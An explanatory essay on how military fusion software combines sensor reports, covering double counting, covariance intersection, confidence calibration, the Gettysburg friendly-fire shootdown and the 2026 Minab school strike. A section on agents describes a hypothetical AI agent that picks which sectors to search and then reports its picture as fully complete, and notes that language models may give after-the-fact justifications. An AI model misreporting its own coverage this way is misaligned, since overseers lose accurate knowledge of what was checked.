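Correcting a mistaken match can have side effects. *Decentralized Multi-View, Multi-Zone Tracking for Scalable Camera Networks* (2026) describes a camera network whose software can undo a match that later evidence contradicts. If two tracks then have the same identity and the software cannot safely restore the old one, it deletes the conflicting track. That may be acceptable in a car park, but a commander would want to know that a contact had disappeared because of an identity conflict.

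### Estimating position

Once the software has grouped the reports, it averages them, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The calculation uses the variance, V, which is the square of the typical error. If the errors are independent, the reciprocals of the variances add up:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Two independent estimates of how far east the minelayer is might each have a typical error of 100 metres, which is a variance of 10,000. Combining them halves the variance to 5,000, so the typical error falls to the square root of that, about 71 metres. The error shrinks because independent mistakes partly cancel, as when one sensor puts the ship too far east and the other puts it too far west.

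If the second estimate is a copy of the first, both are off by the same distance in the same direction, so averaging them leaves the error at 100 metres. Software that has no record of the copying will still apply the formula and report an error of 71 metres.

This can also disrupt the association step. Trackers use the stated error to set how far a new report can be from the expected position and still be added to the track. If the stated error is too small, a new report of the same ship can fall outside that limit and start a second track, so the picture shows two ships instead of one.

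### Assigning identity

The evidence for a contact's identity can come from a transponder, an image, a radio signal or the way the contact moves. Often it comes from another track. BAE Systems' product page *All-Source Track and Identity Fuser (ATIF)* describes how a moving radar track can get its classification from an associated signals or imagery track, which is much easier to classify. This is sensible, but a wrong match also passes on a wrong identity.

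Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a probability as reports arrive. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if hostile ÷ chance of this report if not hostile)

Suppose a contact has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile before any reports arrive. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An intercept station then picks up a type of radio signal that 80 per cent of hostile ships and 20 per cent of other ships use. This report multiplies the odds by 4, to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. Next, an aircraft sees deck equipment that is also four times as common on hostile ships. The odds rise to 4, or an 80 per cent chance.

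The second multiplication is correct only if the reports are independent, which here means that, for someone who already knew whether the ship was hostile, the radio signal would give no further clue about the deck equipment. If the second report came instead from an allied headquarters that had read the intercept station's report and restated its conclusion, it would add no evidence. The right figure would still be 50 per cent, but the screen would show 80, and two more repeats would take it to 98. Real reports often overlap only in part, as when two analysts study the same photograph, and then the right figure usually lies between 50 and 80.

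The starting odds that a track is hostile matter as much as the reports. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, studied the Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. It compared some 41,000 coalition sorties with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a report that multiplies the odds of a hostile track by 1,000 still leaves only a 20 per cent chance that the track is hostile. These starting odds are rough because sorties and engagements are not quite comparable, but any sensible estimate would have been very low. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, in which three crew members died.

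The board blamed several problems, including transponder equipment that performed very poorly, and wrote that the ability to match tracks from different sensors was "simply not there". A battery therefore had little besides its own radar to correct a wrong label. By 2018, the Army had newer Patriot software with improvements meant to reduce false tracks and identify aircraft better, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

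A friendly-fire case from December 2024 involved much newer equipment. The US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which reads coded replies from friendly aircraft, had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Sometimes the display was stale, and sometimes the replies did not correlate with the network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. When they don't correlate, the ship can receive a friendly reply but not link it to the right track.

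Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link used to share positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and that both jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The watch team did not know that the IFF was faulty, and Bayes' rule shows why that was so dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system shows replies from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 100, which raises a prior probability of 20 per cent to 96 per cent. If a fault means that the system shows replies from only half of friendly aircraft, a missing reply looks the same on the screen but only doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 33 per cent.

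Software does not explain the whole incident. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention the equipment faults. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue", and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting the combat system.

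### How one report gets counted twice

Staffs usually duplicate reports by accident. Suppose a frigate sends its track of the minelayer to a destroyer that cannot see the minelayer, and the destroyer rebroadcasts it under a new track number. The frigate mistakes the rebroadcast for an independent report and merges it with its own track. The stated error drops from 100 metres to 71, although nobody has looked at the minelayer again. Engineers call this "data incest", a term Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues use in *Decentralized Data Fusion*.

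*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists less obvious reasons why two sources may not be independent. They may rely on the same map or prior estimate, or one may already contain measurements from the other. A shared prior is especially easy to miss. If two analysts have read that a minelayer left harbour, both will be inclined to see a minelayer in a blurred sixty-metre hull, even if they work from different images.

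A large number of reports can have a similar effect. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that some platforms flood the data stream with reports from a single sensor, and people and computers then give that source too much weight.

Attaching a list of origins to every report would let software recognise its own data when they come back and avoid counting them twice, but Forsling and colleagues consider this cumbersome in general and sometimes impossible. The textbook suggests that units should, where possible, exchange only what each new measurement adds instead of their full conclusions. It also recommends routinely checking how far new measurements fall from the predicted position. If the gap keeps exceeding what the stated error allows, double counting is one possible cause. This check works for position and speed, but identity is harder to test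 because units can seldom confirm during the operation that a ship is, for example, a trawler.

### Covariance intersection and its price

When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, according to Noack, Sijs and colleagues (2017). It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

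Here w is any number between 0 and 1, and software usually picks the value that gives the smallest error. If two estimates each have an error of 100 metres, the combined error is 100 metres whatever the value of w. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through the same case with variances of 1, where ordinary fusion gives 0.5 and covariance intersection gives 1. As long as the error given for each input is not understated, the method never understates the combined error, however much the inputs overlap.

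*State Estimation* (2026) calls the results of covariance intersection pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as fully correlated and cannot benefit from whatever is independent. If the two estimates were independent, it would still give an accuracy of 100 metres when 71 was justified, which discards half the information. An officer who needed an accuracy of 80 metres before firing would have to wait for another look at the ship.

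Covariance intersection still improves the estimate when sensors complement each other. Suppose one radar has an error of 100 metres east–west and 400 metres north–south, and another, looking from a different angle, has the reverse. Ordinary fusion reduces the error to about 97 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights reduces it to about 137 metres, which is less precise but still much more useful than either radar alone, with its 400-metre error in one direction.

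As a compromise, Noack (2017) describes a less cautious variant that calculates the most information the two estimates could share and removes only that. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, regard fusion with no knowledge of the overlap as a mature field and fusion with partial knowledge as still under active research. Military networks probably fall mostly into the partial case, since a staff often knows that two reports share a source without knowing how much they share. None of these methods helps if the reports concern two different ships, such as a minelayer and a trawler, because even a cautious average of their positions may be a place where there is no ship.

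### Where learned models enter

An engineer can read and check the formulas above. Learned models, which get their behaviour from training examples, mostly supply the inputs to those formulas. Image recognition detects objects in video and suggests labels for them, as in Maven's yellow boxes. Entity matching estimates whether a name in a port record and a hull in a photograph belong to the same ship. Text extraction, now often done by language models, turns written messages into database entries.

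Text extraction can introduce errors that go unnoticed. The loading order in the minelayer example mentions forty mines but no ship. If the database form has a field for the ship, a language model may fill it with the most likely name, and later software will treat this guess as evidence that the minelayer is carrying mines. Probasco and colleagues note that such models can produce confident but false statements and made-up justifications that fit what the user expects.

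Image models usually attach a score between 0 and 1 to each label. The usual training doesn't guarantee that this score matches the probability that the label is correct, though it may be close if testers have checked how often each score turns out right in similar conditions. Training raises the score of the correct label on the training images, and many models must divide a total of 1 among the labels they have, so a type of vessel that was never in the training set can still get a high score as something else. Performance also changes with the surroundings. Probasco and colleagues give the example that a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

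Even a score that was accurate on the training images can mislead. Suppose that half the ships in those images were hostile, and that 80 per cent of those with a score of 0.8 really were. The odds that a ship was hostile were 1 before scoring and 4 after, so a score of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4. For a contact with a 20 per cent prior, this raises the probability to 50 per cent. Software that treats the score itself as the probability will show 80 per cent, an error as large as counting a report twice would cause.

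Video makes double counting easy. Ten frames of the same ship from the same angle amount to little more than one report, but software that multiplied the odds by 4 for every frame would raise the probability from 20 per cent to more than 99.999 per cent in under a second of video. Two different models can also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same images.

### What the display leaves out

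After the software fuses the reports, the commander sees a symbol with a label, a course and a speed. Some simplification is necessary, because nobody could use a map that showed every report and every doubt about it. But the symbol usually omits three things a careful staff officer would ask about.

A hostile symbol can look the same whether its source is a direct sighting, a computer-vision model's score or an inference from an empty berth. If the display also drops the list of origins when it sends the track on, the next headquarters can't tell that two matching symbols come from one intercept, and may count that intercept twice even if its software works correctly.

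The fused picture also loses the age of the information. When reports stop, many trackers keep moving a symbol along its last known course, so it looks like one that a radar is still following. After thirty minutes without a report, a ship capable of 12 knots could be anywhere within six nautical miles of its last detected position, an area of about 113 square nautical miles. The SIAP engineers did not score timeliness separately because they reasoned that a picture cannot be complete, clear and accurate without timely data. This is reasonable for an exercise in which testers know where every aircraft is, but a watch officer has no such record and needs to see how old the data is. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes crews who relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

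The map also leaves out rival hypotheses. The software may have estimated a 60 per cent chance that the radar contact and the aircraft's sighting were the same ship and a 40 per cent chance that there were two, but the map shows only one. The risk of error grows with each such choice. If a picture depends on five separate matches, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three. A system can keep the alternatives in its database and let an operator open them with a click, but a busy operator has little reason to click on a symbol that looks like all the others.

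## Stale, missing and inferred information in the picture

Fusion software can get every calculation right and still display something false, because a record may be out of date, held in a system the software cannot reach, or a guess that someone stored as an observation. Comparing reports exposes some of these faults, but reports that all come from the same outdated file will agree.

An old report of a building is harder to doubt than an old report of a ship, because the building's coordinates stay correct for decades even if its use changes. If 2 per cent of the sites in a target database changed use each year (an invented rate), about 18 per cent of the labels would be wrong after ten years without an update, and about a third after twenty, yet every symbol on the map would look as certain as before. Some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The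 Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The online law and policy journal Just Security puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and describes three missiles hitting the compound in quick succession. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a March 2026 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, includes two differing accounts of the time. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, while a father who had come to collect two sons said the first missile hit after he arrived, at about 11:20.

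The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images that the Post studied with outside experts show a wall between the building and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation dated the fence less precisely, to between 2013 and 2016. By either account, the building had been visibly separate from the base for about ten years. The school may have kept some tie to the Guard's navy, but experts told the Post that a school does not become a lawful target because of its location or because it is next to a military base.

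The US record was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each numbered and assigned to an agency that must keep the entry current. A person familiar with the process said the office responsible for this entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, but could not say which. Accounts of the entry also differ: The Decoder describes a naval facility, while one of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory. Central Command officers used the agency's outdated data to produce the coordinates for the strike, according to a New York Times report recounted in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

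In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual typing. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

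The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. An analyst looking at a building labelled as a naval facility will tend to see a naval facility with a yard, and a newer image would probably not have changed that.

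Several checks might have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with US targeting, that reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked. Intelligence officers are also expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, when target data are old. Target vetting, which is optional, tests the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command did it. Two Israeli officials said that the Americans did not discuss this target with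 Israel's military beforehand. Reuters was able to find the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

### The dead and the inquiry

Published counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. Iranian state media reported at least 175 in the first weeks, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The most recent figures are lower and nearly agree. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, listed at least 157 killed and at least 95 wounded in its October update. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gave 156 killed in November, 120 of them children. The later counts are probably better because their compilers had more time to match names and remove duplicates, though Airwars treats its figure as a minimum.

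The official inquiry has been slow. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, according to a reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 12 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", but in July members of Congress were still asking for the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

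As of 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. As of June, the government had publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base.

### Human error or machine speed

Albergotti's sources blame the large staffs of people who study satellite photographs and compile target lists years before any war. The base was a fixed site, probably on a list that Central Command had built up over decades, whereas the military has mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Post much the same and warned against assuming that Maven or a language model was involved. The internal US report is said to have called the strike a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

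A incident from 1988 gives this view some support. The US cruiser Vincennes, which had no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel.

A version of the same argument blames institutions. Human Rights Watch says that US forces had in recent years come to rely on multiple intelligence sources and on teams who advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. It says an attack based on old data suggests these safeguards had broken down, and it rejects the idea of a blameless mistake. Lawfare describes the strike as the kind of error that earlier US practice aimed to prevent, and criticises the Pentagon for scrapping that practice. Amnesty International USA also objects to cuts in the programmes concerned. If these critics are right, software had little to do with the shortage of people to check targets.

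Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can read far more than a human team can. That seems right about a program instructed to search for schools near targets. A program that read only the target database would have found a military site, as the officers did. Image recognition can also fail. In Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has improved since, and searching a business directory is easier than recognising a vehicle through cloud. But Maven was available in February, and either nobody gave it this job or it failed to do it.

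The opposing view is that Maven made the error more likely to go uncorrected. Defense One argues that the strike shows targeting now moves faster than people can validate its steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI tools reduce hours or days of work to seconds. That makes it faster to produce a target list, but not necessarily to check it. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. Another said that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who update entries.

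Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal scholar Natali Gbele, describes how an outdated label might have passed through targeting software to an officer. Software that processes large volumes of intelligence will absorb an outdated label as readily as a current one and carry it into later analysis. By the time an officer sees the target, it has a priority and precise coordinates, which make it look like a finding. Gbele's explanation is plausible, but she offers it as something that could have happened if Maven handled this target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, makes a similar but simpler point. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster.

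The timing of the strike weakens part of this argument. The missiles hit within a few hours of the start of the war, so the target was almost certainly chosen beforehand, when no Iranian launcher was about to fire and officers had time to check it again. Wartime haste would better explain a mistake made later in the war. The timing does not weaken the point about the length of the list, because a long list limits how much checking each entry gets even in peacetime.

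A hypothetical example shows how errors can grow faster than a target list. Suppose one record in a hundred is dangerously out of date, and reviewers with ample time catch nine in ten of those. A list of 100 targets would then contain 0.1 undetected errors on average. If software helps produce a list of 1,000 and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have a tenth of the time for each target. If they now catch only half of the outdated records, five errors remain on average. Errors have increased fiftyfold while the list has grown tenfold, although the software added no false information. The real catch rates are unknown, but some effect of this sort is hard to avoid unless checking grows along with the list.

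So the two accounts conflict less than their supporters suggest. The error began when people let the label go out of date, years before Maven could have affected it. Whether AI helped the error get past later checks is a separate question. O'Connor, summarising other outlets' reports, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, but does not explain what that reliance involved.

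It is fairly safe to conclude from the public record that the United States fired the missiles, that the building had been a school for years, and that the target data were out of date. President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk itself, but Iran has none. The record does not show whether Maven proposed, ranked or merely displayed this target, how long any reviewer spent on it, or whether the 2019 note was in any system that Maven could read. The chief executive of Anthropic, whose language model Maven then used, said he did not know whether or how the model had helped to select targets. The Pentagon's investigators presumably have logs that would answer most of these questions.

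### An agent that judges its own coverage

People maintained the Minab entry badly. AI agents could also leave gaps in an operating picture, but in a different way. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with invented scenarios, which show how a fault could arise but not how often it does.

One scenario concerns a "system that grades its own picture". An agent chooses which sensors to query, and so determines what evidence there is about whether the picture is complete. Suppose an agent watches a strait divided into ten sectors, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing an unreported vessel. It queries sensors covering seven sectors, each of which would detect a vessel nine times out of ten, and they find nothing. The chance of a hidden vessel falls to about 1 per cent in each of those sectors. It is still 10 per cent in each of the other three, so there is a 27 per cent chance that at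 least one of them holds a vessel. The map shows no vessels in any of the ten sectors, with no difference between those that were checked and those that were not. If the agent measures completeness by the share of its queries that received an answer, it will report that the picture is 100 per cent complete.

The agent may have had a sensible reason for skipping those sectors, such as slow sensors there or earlier queries that found nothing. The choice can also reinforce itself, because an agent that searches mainly where it has found ships before will find more ships there, which gives it more reason to search there again.

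A watch officer can fall into the same habit. But in a conventional headquarters, other staff usually plan where the sensors look, so somebody has a list of the places nobody has covered. If one agent both maintains the picture and plans the sensors, nobody can compare the picture with that list unless the designers keep a separate record of sensors and sectors. A headquarters could also have someone else check places at random. If the agent reports that it is tracking 95 per cent of the vessels, and the checks find twenty vessels, six of them untracked, the agent's estimate is far too high. These checks take sensor time away from the agent's other tasks, which a commander short of aircraft may resent.

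Discovering a failure late does more harm when several agents pass work among themselves. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents delegate to one another, activity speeds up and failures affect the operational picture sooner.

### What the next watch inherits

In the other scenario, a relieving officer takes over a picture and cannot tell which parts were observed and which the machine inferred. In the minelayer example, the agent's notes at 04:00 describe the contact as a minelayer with a hull about sixty metres long, carrying forty mines, 26 nautical miles from the strait. Only the hull length comes straight from a sensor. The agent inferred the ship's identity from an empty berth and a shape on the deck. It took the number of mines from a loading order that named no ship, and it calculated the distance from a radar contact that was fifty minutes old.

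Even if each inference is reasonable, the conclusion may be doubtful. Suppose the agent estimated an 80 per cent chance that the contact was the minelayer and, if so, a 70 per cent chance that the mines were aboard. The chance that the contact was the minelayer with forty mines aboard is then only 56 per cent, but the relieving officer reads the conclusion as a fact.

The loss matters most when new information arrives. If a patrol boat reports fishing nets on the deck, an officer who knows the ship's identity was a guess can drop that guess at once, but one who believes four established facts point to a minelayer may decide the patrol boat is looking at the wrong ship. The agent could make the same mistake if it stores its past conclusions in the same form as sensor reports, because it might then count its own earlier guess as evidence.

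Human officers can also fail to pass on which parts of the picture were guesswork when they hand over, particularly at night. But the outgoing officer is still nearby and can usually remember. An AI agent can also answer questions about its notes, but a language model may give a convincing reason that played no part in the original inference. A reliable answer has to come from a record made at the time of the inference.

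Enemy deception can exploit all of these faults. A sensor may report a decoy accurately, with the error entering only when someone decides what the object is. An enemy can also hide. Air Force Times quotes a complaint from the war in Ukraine that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Corrupted data are worse in one respect, since they can alter the software's record of places that no sensor is currently watching. A second source helps if the enemy would have had to deceive it separately.

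### Do staffs filter any less?

A NATO white paper warns that people come to mistake a filtered display for ground truth, meaning the situation as it actually is. The mistake is understandable because a map looks like a measurement, with coordinates, clean symbols and no named author. A commander who would question a captain's briefing may have no obvious person to question about a symbol. The display also doesn't mark what the filter removed, so viewers can't tell from it that anything is missing.

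Staffs have always filtered information too, down to the slides in a morning briefing, which weakens this as an argument against machines. As far as anyone has reported, for example, no algorithm judged the Minab note unimportant. A person wrote it in one system, other people worked in another, and the commanders saw a target list without it. Before computers, a paper note might also have failed to reach them.

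Machine filtering has an advantage over filtering by a staff officer. A program can log every report it excluded, and an engineer can change the rule and run it again to see what would have appeared, which isn't possible with an officer's judgment. A headquarters benefits from this only if it keeps the logs and gives someone time to read them.

The warning is therefore strongest where software makes filtering more uniform, since staff officers with different habits leave out different things and may notice the gaps when they talk. It is also stronger for displays that hide their sources than for those that let users open them. There is little reason to conclude that a commander with paper maps and a human staff had a more accurate picture.

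### Which remedy fits which fault

The faults have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Fault | Remedy | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A label that used to be right | An age stamp giving the date of the last observation | Anything that changed after that date |
| A correction in an unconnected system | Links from each entry to its sources, across databases | A note that nobody opens |
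| A guess that looks like an observation | A mark on each inference that stays with it when the record moves | A mistaken observation |
| An area nobody searched, or one error behind every report | A recheck by other people using other sources | An error that the other sources share |

An age stamp is easy to add, but it must show when someone last established what a building was used for. That is different from the date of the last edit, or even the last photograph. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry. If the stamp had shown the date of the last review, the entry would have looked more current after each one.

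A link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have addressed the Minab failure most directly, but officers with a thousand targets to approve may not open the linked notes. A stricter design would automatically suspend a target whenever a linked note disputed its label, until someone resolved the dispute. This would produce false alarms, and an enemy who could plant such notes could protect real military sites. Marking inferences would have helped less, because the label had been accurate when the building belonged to the base and could have passed as an observation.

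An independent recheck would probably have caught the error even without the analyst's note, and it need not have taken long. Rechecking the first day's thousand targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. Israel's military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites before the war. Rechecking becomes harder once fighting starts and new targets arrive every day. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Journalists identified this school from open sources, as Gbele points out, drawing on another lawyer's argument, so it is hard to argue that a check was infeasible for the Pentagon.

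The recheck has to use different sources as well as different staff, because a second analyst who opens the same database will find the same label. Some targeting experts hope for an automated comparison with public maps that would flag any target shown there as a school or clinic and send it to a person. This looks like one of the better uses of AI in targeting, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. Public maps also have gaps, so a map that shows no school is weak evidence that none is there.

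Lewis would add a check after the strike. He argues that without one, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. He also says that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

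## How machines convey findings and uncertainty to people

A label that shows how old a report is, or marks it as an inference, helps a commander only if the commander reads it the way its designer meant it. Software can present a finding in several forms, and each can hide uncertainty. A map symbol has an exact position even when the ship could be anywhere within six miles. An alert turns a probability into a yes or no, and when there is no alert, an officer can't tell whether the software found nothing or a sensor is off. A score may appear on the screen without an explanation of what it measures. Written summaries and answers to questions are probably the easiest forms to misunderstand, even though they are the easiest to read.

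People can misread a correct display. Crew members on the USS Vincennes reported that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending while the ship's own equipment recorded it climbing.

### Meaning the same thing

People in conversation rely on common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe as their mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. A statement becomes part of the common ground only when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their purpose. Listeners give evidence of understanding by nodding, saying "uh huh", or replying in a way that fits. Clark and Brennan regard a fitting reply as excellent evidence. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* extends this account to conversations with machines.

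A fitting reply from software is much weaker evidence. Suppose that at 14:30 an officer asks an assistant built on a language model whether anything hostile is near a supply convoy now. The assistant turns the question into a database search and answers that there are no hostile units near the convoy. The answer fits the question perfectly, but all three key words meant something different in the search:

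- **Near.** The officer meant close enough to attack the convoy. The software searched within 5 kilometres of the convoy's last reported position, which dates from 14:10. At 30 kilometres an hour the convoy has since moved 10 kilometres, so it is no longer inside the circle that the software searched.
- **Now.** The officer meant at this moment. The software counted any track updated in the past hour, and so left out a mortar team that a drone saw 70 minutes ago and that may not have moved.
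- **Hostile.** The officer meant anything that might attack. The software counted only tracks with a hostile label, which excluded two unidentified trucks parked beside the road, 2 kilometres ahead of the convoy.

The convoy will reach the trucks in four minutes. Nothing in the answer would prompt the officer to ask again, but an analyst in the same room would probably have asked what "near" meant or mentioned the trucks anyway.

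Clark and Brennan describe several ways people check that they are talking about the same thing. A listener can describe it in different words, point at it, or confirm one part before the speaker goes on. Software can imitate all of these. The assistant could have answered that it found no track with a hostile label within 5 kilometres of the convoy's 14:10 position, and that there were two unidentified vehicles further along the road. Drawing the search circle on the map would have been even quicker, because the officer would have seen immediately that it was in the wrong place. Repeating the officer's words would not have revealed the misunderstanding, because the two sides already agreed on the words.

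These checks take time. According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimise the work that both sides put into a conversation. An officer who asks fifty questions in a watch will soon stop reading definitions. But how well people need to understand each other depends on the purpose of the conversation. A headquarters could agree on default meanings for routine questions and require an explicit check before anyone fires or changes a convoy's route.

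### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

A widely used scheme for deciding what to put on the screen comes from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They define transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their scheme adapts an older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. For software that advises the convoy, the three levels might look like this:

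1. **What the system is doing:** it recommends leaving the main road at the next junction.
2. **Why:** there is fog on the main road, and the plan requires drivers to keep the vehicle in front in sight.
3. **What it expects:** the convoy will arrive 25 minutes late, with a 70 per cent chance of arriving before dark. The estimate of uncertainty belongs here.

Chen and colleagues think that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, not the reason for it. That is reasonable for a driver with ten seconds to choose, but the reason is often the only part a person can check against outside knowledge. If the screen gives fog as a reason, an officer who has just heard from a patrol that the fog has lifted can reject the recommendation. If it shows only an action and a forecast, the officer cannot know that the patrol's report matters.

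Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. Showing more of an unreliable tool's workings should make people trust it less. The aim is for people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, so an experiment has to measure both. A rise in trust or acceptance alone could mean that people are following more wrong advice.

### When 80 per cent means 80 per cent

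A system's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the labels that a program gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should turn out to be correct. Testers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

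ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of predictions in group i, N is the total number, aᵢ is the share of the group that was correct, and cᵢ is the group's average stated confidence. Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles and testers later establish what each one was:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
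| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |

The error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.095, so the stated confidence is off by 9.5 percentage points on average.

That average hides the most dangerous error in the table, which is in the labels with 95 per cent confidence. An officer is most likely to act on these labels and would expect one in twenty to be wrong, but one in five is. The measured error also depends on how the testers group the predictions. If they put all 100 in one group, the average confidence is 76.5 per cent and the accuracy is 71 per cent. The error then falls to 5.5 points because the program's underconfidence in its low-confidence labels cancels some of its overconfidence in the high-confidence ones.

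Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help people decide which labels to check. A program that is right 75 per cent of the time and gives every label 75 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't show which labels are more likely to be wrong.

A person's trust in a system can also be calibrated, meaning that they rely on the system more where it is more often right. Richard and colleagues point out that this requires a defined performance baseline to compare the trust with. Such a baseline is hard to maintain for AI agents, because an agent with three months of accumulated memory may not behave as it did in testing.

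### What explanations do to people's choices

Explanations seem to help people accept good advice more than they help them reject bad advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right three times in four. The display showed only how much weight the adviser gave each factor in half the missions, and added graphs of how it had calculated every score in the other half.

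With the graphs, students accepted about 91 per cent of the correct advice, up from 86 per cent, and decided a second faster. But they rejected 73 per cent of the wrong advice, almost the same as the 72 per cent they rejected without the graphs. The graphs contained evidence of the adviser's mistakes, such as a missing symbol for a factor it had overlooked, but students still followed about seven wrong recommendations in every hundred missions.

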